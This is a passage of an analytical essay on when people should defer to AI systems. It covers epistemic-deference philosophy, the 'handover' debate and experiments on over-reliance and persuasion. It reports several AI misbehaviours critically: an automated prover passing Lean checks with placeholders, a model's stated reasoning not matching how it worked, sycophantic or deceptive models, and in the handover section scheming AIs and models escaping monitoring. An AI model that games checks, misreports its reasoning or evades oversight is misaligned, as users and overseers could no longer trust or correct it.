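Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his group had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published the work, but they had used Claude regularly for the past three years. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He admits he has no proof that Anthropic used any of it. He thinks it more likely that the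 company's scientists already knew of the system and steered the agents towards it.

Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says its biologists can't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic had acknowledged the enzyme was already known and claimed only the pattern beside it as new.

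Who found the pattern first matters less here than it does to Mestre. In Boden's terms, an idea can be new to whoever has it without being new in history, so Claude could have found the pattern for itself even if Mestre found it first. His suspicions matter more, because an agent that had already seen the answer, or had been given data chosen to lead to it, would have shown much less judgement. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the full prompts and the agents' records. Outsiders could also give the same database to a model whose training data ends before Mestre began using Claude, although an older model might fail only because it is weaker.

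Mestre also says the enzymes are nothing like CRISPR. He identifies them as retrons, a known type that makes DNA from an RNA template. Anthropic agrees that nobody knows what the system does, but says its first experiments suggest that people could program it as they do CRISPR. Only laboratory work can show whether Mestre is right. If he is, the agent noticed something important, but its makers misread what it was.

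### Driverless cars and the twenty-hour driver

LeCun's reply to Musk, that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, concerns how much practice a system needs, not how well it ends up driving. Driverless cars now have a strong driving record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared 56.7 million miles its cars had driven by January 2025 with human drivers in the same areas. Its researchers reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company was assessing its own product, but the difference is large. Teenagers are also a low standard, since American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers.

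LeCun is right that this isn't level 5. Waymo's cars work only in areas the company has prepared for, and they can request advice from remote staff. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across San Francisco, many of the cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo explained that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but that cars sometimes request confirmation from a person that the rule applies, and too many had sent requests at once.

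Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, illustrate LeCun's point better. In late 2025 the city's school district recorded about twenty cases of them driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Some of these happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but the district's police said that those they fined rarely did it again. One fine may be enough for a human driver because she already knows what a child might do on getting off a bus.

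None of this is direct evidence about Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because Waymo builds and trains its software specifically for driving. In 2025, Andon Labs tested language models more directly by having them control a robot vacuum cleaner and run office errands, such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, compared with 95 per cent for people. Those models are now well out of date, so the gap may have changed.

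Robots whose models learn from movement as well as text have done better. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes that weren't in its training data, where it could put dishes in a sink or make a bed. The company reported that the model couldn't open drawers with unfamiliar handles, and that it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away. An eight-year-old would rarely do that, so LeCun's other comparison still seems right for housework.

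A fairer version of the driving comparison would give the machine an equivalent of the teenager's first seventeen years of experience. Researchers could take a robot that has finished its general training and a person, choose a skill that neither has practised, give both the same lessons, and count the hours each needs to learn it.

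## When it is rational to defer to an AI system

A passenger in a driverless taxi accepts the car's judgement over her own, and she can cite crash statistics to justify doing so. Most people who use AI have no such figures for the question they are asking. Philosophers call it epistemic deference when someone adopts another's judgement because it is more likely to be right than their own. They developed their theories about patients and doctors, or novices and experts, and have only recently applied them to machines.

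### Bostrom's principle

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposes a principle of epistemic deference. He argues that a superintelligence's beliefs will probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, and that we "should therefore defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible." This looks hard to dispute, because anyone who defers to a more reliable source will be right more often.

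The principle depends on three conditions that are easy to overlook. The system must be better than us on the matter at hand, not just on most matters. It must also report what it believes or, for those who doubt that machines have beliefs, give the answer its information best supports. A model that flatters or deliberately misleads its users fails this condition, even if it contains the right answer. Finally, we must be able to tell that the system meets both conditions. Otherwise it isn't rational to defer to it, even if it is in fact competent and honest.

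A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would almost always meet the superiority condition, but that wouldn't make its reports honest or give us a way to check them. With existing systems, we can't take any of the conditions for granted.

### Treating someone as an expert

Probability theory gives deference an exact meaning. Let *A* be a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and let *P* stand for your own probabilities. You treat a forecaster as an expert on *A* if, for every number *x*,

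*P*(*A* | the forecaster's probability for *A* is *x*) = *x*

If you learn that she puts the chance of rain at 80 per cent, you do too. The rule also applies before you hear from her. If you think she is equally likely to say 80 per cent or 20 per cent, your own probability should be 50 per cent, the average of the two.

Whether you should treat her this way depends partly on what you already know. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days in a town, and the forecaster says "30 per cent" every morning. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that it rains as often as she says it will. A visitor who knows nothing about the local weather should adopt her figure, but a resident who can see black clouds should not.

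The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished in 2004 between database experts, who have more information than we do, and analyst experts, who are better at judging what the information shows. An analyst expert may not know about the clouds, so the resident should tell her about them and then adopt her answer. If *E* is the extra evidence, the rule becomes

*P*(*A* | *E*, and the forecaster's probability for *A* given *E* is *x*) = *x*

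Users can easily treat a language model this way, because they can type their evidence into the conversation. But they have to realise which evidence the model lacks, and a sycophantic model may give their evidence too much weight because it came from them.

### Preemption and total evidence

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued for preemption, an idea she adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On this view, an authority's judgement replaces your own reasons for or against a belief rather than being added to them. Jennifer Lackey defends the rival total-evidence view, on which an expert is more like an adviser. The expert's opinion may count heavily, but you consider it together with everything else you know.

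The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose an authority answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and you answer 70 per cent correctly. If you sometimes follow your own opinion when you disagree, and have no special skill at choosing when, you will be right less than 90 per cent of the time.

Preemption leaves out how agreement or disagreement with the authority should affect your confidence. On the same figures, if your mistakes are independent of the authority's, you are both right on 63 per cent of questions and both wrong on 3 per cent. The authority alone is right on 27 per cent, and you alone are right on 7 per cent. The authority's answer is therefore correct about 95 per cent of the time when you agree (63 out of 66) and about 79 per cent of the time when you disagree (27 out of 34). You should accept it in both cases, as Zagzebski says, but with much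 less confidence when you disagree. A doctor who is only 79 per cent sure might order another test before operating. In practice people and their advisers often make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

The two views sometimes give the same result. Suppose an AI system puts the chance that a patient has pneumonia at 90 per cent, which is odds of 9 to 1. The doctor has noticed a symptom that, given everything else the system used, is four times as likely if the patient doesn't have pneumonia. If the system didn't know about the symptom, the odds should fall to 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent. If it had already taken the symptom into account, they should stay at 9 to 1, since lowering them would count the same evidence twice. A doctor who leaves them there has weighed all the evidence correctly, even though she seems to be letting the system preempt her own reasons.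 But she has to know which evidence the system has already used, and that is difficult to find out.

### Lange's conditions for deferring to a machine

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI, starting from Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority. On this definition, an authority is someone or something you correctly believe to be in a substantially better position than you in some domain, and able and prepared to help you reach your goals there. Some philosophers also require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to communicate reasons. Rico Hauswald doesn't, and argues that some AI systems may count as artificial epistemic authorities. Lange agrees. He rejects the stricter definitions partly because he finds it very plausible that AI systems already play this role, but this argument won't persuade anyone who holds those definitions.

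Lange thinks three standard objections to preemption become more serious when the authority is a machine, though he sees why preemption is especially tempting in that case. Some machines are more accurate than human experts, don't get tired and improve quickly. He adds that they work without social or economic pressure, which is doubtful, since the companies that train them are under a great deal of it.

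An authority may not have considered something that a layperson knows. An AI system's good track record can make users assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Lackey objects that preemption can trap people in a corrupt community, because they have given up the reasons they would need to question its leaders. Lange adds that AI systems can control what people see and don't show the hesitation or incoherence that might expose a bad human expert. The last objection is that people who replace their reasons with a verdict lose their own basis for the belief. A human doctor can usually give them a new basis by explaining her diagnosis, but many AI systems only return an answer.

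The complaint that AI systems don't explain their answers applies more to a program that classifies X-rays than to a current language model, which will give reasons at length. Those reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer, as when Claude said it had carried the 1 in a sum it had worked out another way. A user can still check whether the reasons support the conclusion, and if they do, they can give her a good basis for believing it even though the model reached it differently.

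Lange's alternative is to defer to a proven system by default but to withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions. Take a hospital system that reads chest X-rays. A doctor should reconsider if:

- the question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system, for example because the patient is a child and the trials included only adults;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as a habit of mistaking old scars for tumours;
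- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the doctor has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider, such as where the patient has been travelling.

Lange claims three advantages for this account. Experts have to stay alert to the four conditions, which should help them keep their skills. The account also gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral ideas such as accountability, and it explains why distrust of an unproven system can be rational. He concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities, though some narrow medical-imaging systems come close.

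The account is less opposed to preemption than Lange suggests. A doctor who finds that none of the four conditions applies simply defers, and defenders of preemption also allow exceptions. On a full total-evidence view, her own reading of the X-ray would affect her confidence every time, as in the calculation that gave 95 and 79 per cent. The condition about disagreement needs refining now that anyone can put a question to five language models in a minute. One of them will often disagree, and the other four may agree only because they were trained on much the same text.

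### Whether an authority has to understand

Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argued in 2024 that no AI system can be an expert, however accurate its predictions, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. They think a person and a system can together become an expert and an authority if she has properly made the system part of her own thinking. This combination is much like the distributed system described by Chen and colleagues. They may be right about how to use the word "expert", but a doctor can't use their definition to decide what to believe when she and the system disagree.

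A parent is right to trust a thermometer over her own hand on a child's forehead, even though the thermometer understands nothing. Its reliability is enough to justify deferring to it, but people know it is reliable because they understand how it works. They know not to rely on a mercury thermometer in an Antarctic winter, for instance, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C. Neither the makers nor the users of a language model can say exactly where it stops being reliable.

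If the system itself understands the subject, that could partly make up for this, because it would have a good chance of handling a changed case. A system that relies on a shortcut may fail without warning, as the networks trained on shortest taxi routes did when detours were introduced.

### A vet and her unfamiliar cases

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A vet uses a system that diagnoses familiar cases correctly 95 per cent of the time and unfamiliar ones 55 per cent of the time. She is right 70 per cent of the time on both. If 12.5 per cent of her cases are unfamiliar, always deferring gives her an accuracy of

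0.875 × 95% + 0.125 × 55% = 90%

If she defers only on the familiar cases, the 55 becomes 70 and the total is about 92 per cent.

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Always defer | Defer only on familiar cases | Never defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| 12.5% | 90% | 92% | 70% |
| 25% | 85% | 89% | 70% |
| 50% | 75% | 83% | 70% |
| 62.5% | 70% | 79% | 70% |

In an ordinary year, the vet gains very little by using her own judgement. If a new disease makes most of her cases unfamiliar, always deferring can leave her no better off than if she had never bought the system. She can't detect this from the system's published accuracy, which predates the disease.

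The middle column applies only if the vet always recognises an unfamiliar case. When she decides an unfamiliar case herself instead of deferring to the system, her chance of being right rises by 15 percentage points. When she decides a familiar case herself, it falls by 25 points, and familiar cases are ordinarily seven times as common. So even if she spots every unfamiliar case, she will do worse overall than if she always deferred if she also decides more than about 8.6 per cent of the familiar ones herself. This is a good practical argument for preemption, because overruling a better judge helps only people who are good at choosing when to do it. Experiments with AI advice can test how well people make that choice.

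The example also shows why it matters whether AI systems understand what they are doing. If the vet's system understood animal disease, its accuracy on unfamiliar cases would probably be much closer to 95 per cent than to 55 per cent. She can't tell from its score on familiar cases whether it has that understanding, so she needs tests on changed cases, or evidence about how the system reaches its answers.

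### Answers that people can check

Some answers hardly require deference because they are easy to check. If a system reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers faster than they could find them, and then believe the answer because of their own check. A formal proof comes close to this, although most people still have to trust the programs that check it and the experts who vetted the statement it proves.

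Other questions have no such check. Whether two companies should merge, or whether a new AI model is safe to release, may become clear only years later, and nobody can see how the alternative would have turned out. A user has to infer the system's reliability on these questions from its record on questions that can be checked. That inference is risky if training rewarded the system for answers that human judges approved of, because judges who mostly approved of true answers when they could check them may have approved of whatever sounded right when they couldn't.

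Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, warns that institutions may come to depend on systems whose reasoning they can't examine, which he calls "indispensability without intelligibility". He proposes requiring AI systems that do consequential reasoning to state the claims a decision depends on in a form that other programs can check. He admits that such a check can't show whether the premises are true, whether the system pursued the right objective, or whether anyone asked the right question. For example, a bank could have a flawless proof that a portfolio minimises risk under an incorrect model of the market.

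Park argues that formal checking depends on mathematicians and can't replace them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. When one team asked an automated system to formalise the disproof in Lean, the system filled a gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another team completed the formalisation only by assuming two deep theorems without proof. In each case, someone had to know enough number theory to see what was missing. Park fears that America is training too few mathematicians. Harvard, for example, has cut its intake of doctoral students by more than half.

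This is a strong argument for keeping experts, but not against deferring to machines. Park compares mathematicians to the engineers who stay on at an automated water-treatment plant, who don't overrule the machinery every day. The vet's 70 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar cases is the skill worth preserving. If she loses practice and falls to 55 per cent, she gains nothing by taking those cases back. The argument would be weaker if the system became better than her on unfamiliar cases too, although Park would say that someone must still be able to ask whether it answered the right question.

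### Values

Most people would take an expert's word about which mushrooms are poisonous, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because an adviser said so, even a wise one. Philosophers disagree about why. Sarah McGrath points out that we have no independent way to check who is reliable about morality, whereas anyone can check whether a forecaster was right about yesterday's rain. Alison Hills argues that morality requires us to understand why an act is wrong, and that taking an adviser's word doesn't give us that understanding. Paulina Sliwa replies that people often ask friends for moral advice, and that taking it can be sensible.

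Some deference that seems moral is about facts. A woman deciding whether her father should move into a care home may ask an AI system how people with his condition usually fare in each setting. She can defer on that and still decide for herself how much his wish to stay at home should count. But what the system mentions can influence that decision too, so she may defer more than she realises.

Bostrom proposed his principle with values in mind, because chapter 13 is about which goals to give a superintelligence. He thinks our present moral beliefs probably contain serious errors, so he would delegate part of the choice to the superintelligence. He discusses, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to have it work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. But people would still have to choose the procedure, including whose wishes count and how to combine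 them. They can't make that choice by deferring to the result, because the result depends on it.

Deferring can have drawbacks even when the advice is good. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that people keep their capacity for practical judgement only by using it. They acknowledge the objection that people harmed by bad judgements may reasonably prefer fairer results from a machine. A defendant has little reason to accept a worse verdict so that the judge can stay in practice. The argument works better for things that people value doing themselves. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who had Claude optimise a tool-assisted speedrun, which uses software to finish a game as fast as possible, of Pokémon Blue. The friend had never run the game, and he got a world record after a couple of days of prompting. But someone who makes speedruns for the pleasure of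 working them out would gain nothing by having Claude do it.

### Who decides

Even a perfect adviser on facts and values wouldn't automatically have a right to rule. The political philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that someone should be in charge from the fact that they know best. Raz, whose theory of authority Zagzebski borrowed, similarly held that following an authority isn't justified when deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, as in choosing whom to marry. People disagree about how many political decisions are like that.

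This became a public argument in late 2026, after the essayist Scott Alexander published *Against Against Handover*. *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) explains that Alexander distinguishes two views. Successionists think AI should succeed people as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AI systems, which reliably share those interests, may serve them best by taking positions of control. Alexander rejects successionism and finds handoverism plausible. In his boldest proposal, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit" (quoted in *Handing over humanity*, Teslo, 2026).

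Others argue that people will have little choice but to defer. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* expects avoiding deference to become uncompetitive and controlling sufficiently capable systems to become infeasible. The post therefore considers letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors and making strategic decisions, provided they aren't scheming against us. Its author thinks this is safest with systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. In his lecture *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, describes how people could hand over control without ever deciding to. If human managers only slow a company down, its owners will be tempted to let AI run it, and if every company does the same, people will no longer control the economy. Ball thinks we should avoid this.

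Teslo's main objection is about consent. She doesn't see what democracy would mean once an AI directed society, or when most of humanity would have agreed to that. She also asks how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. An employee of an AI lab told her that handing control to AI wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying, which, as she says, is a remarkably low standard for a good future.

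The heads of the leading companies also say they oppose handing control to AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with the company on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. The company still considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman had already said that preventing a gradual handover would mean dealing with competitive pressure and both accidental and deliberate transfers of control. Brockman added that models may become harder for researchers to monitor as the models do more of their computation without writing it out.

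*Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, prints a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a report by the news site Axios that suggested he favoured surrendering human decisions to AI. Amodei says that people have defended autocracy since antiquity by claiming that it makes better or faster decisions. He would not trade legitimacy for efficiency even if the claim were true, and he applies the same argument to government by AI. He distinguishes such government from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he often favours.

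That distinction is sound for a single task but blurs as AI systems take on more tasks. If they gather a minister's evidence, draft her options and predict the effects of each option, she still signs the decision but may have little basis for choosing differently. Amodei concedes part of this when he says that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

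thezvi also opposes handover but doubts that the companies have an alternative. He notes that Boaz Barak, who wants people to keep control with the help of AI monitoring, would need a cap on the rate of progress and doesn't know a good way to set one. OpenAI's proposed limits face the same difficulty, since they would have to bind every developer. thezvi puts it bluntly: "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." The only stable alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

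Much of this disagreement is about Bostrom's hidden conditions. Alexander's proposal applies only once people are satisfied that the AI is aligned, and Teslo doubts that they ever could be. Amodei would refuse to defer even then, because he thinks that knowing best doesn't confer a right to govern. An argument from competition doesn't address either objection, because even if it shows that people will hand over control, it doesn't show that the systems deserve it.

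Handover is also harder to reverse than ordinary deference. The vet can stop deferring as soon as she notices that her cases have changed. A society run by a superintelligence would be an unfamiliar case from the start, and by the time people noticed a mistake, they might have no way to regain control. A temporary handover would be less risky, but people would need to keep institutions capable of resuming control. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that keeping the institutions probably wouldn't be enough, because the people in them could lose the ability to make the decisions.

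## How people use AI advice in experiments

Like the vet, anyone who uses AI advice has to decide when to overrule it. Experimenters know which pieces of advice were wrong, so they can measure how well people do this, and so far people have mostly done it badly.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Researchers can express both as rates. For instance, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) defines over-reliance as the chance that people rely on an AI system when it is wrong.

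As a made-up example, suppose three people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, with advice from a system that gets 80 of them right. Because each question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

| User | Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 of 80 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80 |
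| Follows 70 answers at random | 24 of 80 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 62 |
| Follows 70 answers selectively | 12 of 80 (15%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 86 |

The second and third users follow the advice equally often, so a measure of how much they trust the system would not distinguish them. Yet one does much worse than someone who follows all the advice, and the other does better because she catches 18 wrong answers, though she also rejects 12 right ones. A low rate of over-reliance means little by itself, since anyone can reduce it to zero by ignoring the system.

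### People working with AI before 2024

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It compared results on different scales using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

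People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks.

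| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling a system that can. If that explanation is right, human judgement will add less to AI advice as systems overtake people at more tasks, at least where the person makes the final decision, as was the case in over 95 per cent of the systems they analysed.

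Most of the experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (0.19), but there were too few results to rule out chance. The experiments can't have used the chatbots of 2026, so their averages are now mainly of historical interest. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is also a demanding test, because a user often doesn't know in advance which is better.

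### A chatbot with instructions to be wrong

To measure over-reliance on a chatbot, experimenters need to control when it makes mistakes. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the solver must work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people first think of 100.

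Participants answered seven puzzles of this type. Most could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a chat window as much as they liked. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent right. Those who had access to it got 71.0 per cent right when it was told to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was told to be wrong, although they opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for the others, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

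In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table shows both error rates on puzzles where participants consulted the chatbot.

| Experiment and condition | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
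| First, with the chatbot | 7.3% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 19.7% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 12.4% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 7.8% | 57.7% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where someone deliberately hands over a task but keeps thinking about the problem, as with a calculator. People were more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test.

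The over-reliance rates probably exaggerate the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to reach unaided, so some participants would have given them anyway. Participants may also have thought hard about the explanation and found it convincing. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence, because it comes from comparing people who had the chatbot with people who didn't.

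Over all the puzzles in the first experiment, people did better on average with the chatbot, getting about 51 per cent right compared with 46 per cent without it. If they behaved the same way however often it was wrong, they would gain from having it as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. The threshold is probably this low because people consulted it mainly on puzzles they would have got wrong, and because they rejected wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational.

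The results may well apply to models after GPT-4o, because the experimenters decided when it would be wrong. The same behaviour would do less harm with a more reliable model. Someone who follows 80 per cent of a system's wrong answers will adopt 4 mistakes per 100 questions if the system is wrong on 5 of them, and fewer than one if it is wrong on only 1. But people who rarely see a mistake may become worse at noticing one, and an experiment with seven puzzles can't show whether they do.

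The paper is a preprint, and its authors acknowledge that these puzzles test only one kind of reasoning. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the authors' business school, presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people. That may be true, but managers know much more about their own work than these participants knew about the puzzles.

### Why patients did worse than their chatbots

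In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot had the exact question, but someone who feels ill has to decide what to tell it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in a written scenario, then decided what care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

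Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, such as the NHS website.

When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

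Some of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Across all the conversations, the models named a relevant condition about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the full scenario.

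The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 39 per cent were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models were also sometimes inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

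The comparison between the models and their users may be slightly unfair. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that named several would have had an advantage. The participants also weren't really ill, and a person in pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to describe it well.

All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models' gains would carry over to real users. The underlying difficulty is that patients often don't know which symptoms matter. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, could prevent many of these failures. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the distributed system of person and model did worse than the trained system alone.

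The researchers also replaced the participants with another language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on exam questions or simulated patients could therefore miss the problem.

### Persuasion by weight of information

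Doctors can agree on answers to medical scenarios, but many of the questions people discuss with AI have no agreed answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI systems could change people's minds about British policies. In its four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

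The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters came back after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved ratings 4.1 points more than they did.

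The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote nearly 300 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims predicted persuasion better (*R*² = 0.89) than the number of *accurate* claims did (0.75). These are correlations between group averages, so they don't show that each extra claim changes someone's mind.

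People seemed unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The experiments suggest that people are poor at screening a fast stream of claims from any source. They don't show special deference to AI, because participants didn't know whether they were talking to a machine.

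In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. But most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

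Stronger models have appeared since, and they may be more persuasive. The finding that people can't pick out false claims is more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the model is.

### Fluent and human-like wording

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give a plausible reason why fluency might increase trust. Until recently, only people could hold a long and varied conversation, so we are used to taking fluent language as a sign of understanding. In the 1960s, people attributed understanding even to ELIZA, a simple chatbot written by Joseph Weizenbaum. Freire and colleagues call this *linguistic pareidolia* and compare it to seeing faces in clouds. Their review is mainly conceptual and doesn't measure whether such impressions change what people believe.

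Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence that seeming human wasn't the main reason the AI persuaded people. Limiting it to short, slow messages made people rate it 7.5 points more human-like but reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Seeming human might still have helped a little, because the limit also removed information, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

There is stronger evidence that explanatory detail can increase people's trust in an answer, regardless of the answer's accuracy. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged news headlines or trivia after an AI system had called each statement true or false, with or without an explanation. Deceptive systems that gave explanations convinced people more than honest ones did. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025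 that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

### What has improved reliance

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, payment and feedback reduced both error rates, whereas a measure that only makes people more suspicious will reduce one and raise the other. But the researchers introduced them together, so we can't tell which helped. Immediate feedback is also rare outside a laboratory; a patient, for example, doesn't learn within seconds whether a chatbot's diagnosis was right.

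**Stated confidence.** Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people how confident an AI system was made no significant difference on average. Language models can also express doubt in words, which has worked better. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. In practice, this helps only if the system expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. If it expressed doubt about everything, people would soon learn to ignore those phrases.

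In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. People had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or request it. Together these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less, and they helped mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking. A commercial chatbot that made users wait would probably lose them to one that didn't. People who decide first may also be reluctant to change their answer when the AI is right.

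**Explanations.** Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot gave an explanation with every wrong answer. An explanation should help when it makes the answer easier to check than to work out. For the widget puzzle, "each machine takes five minutes to make one widget" helps because readers can see that it is true. If readers can't check an explanation, it only gives them another reason to believe the answer.

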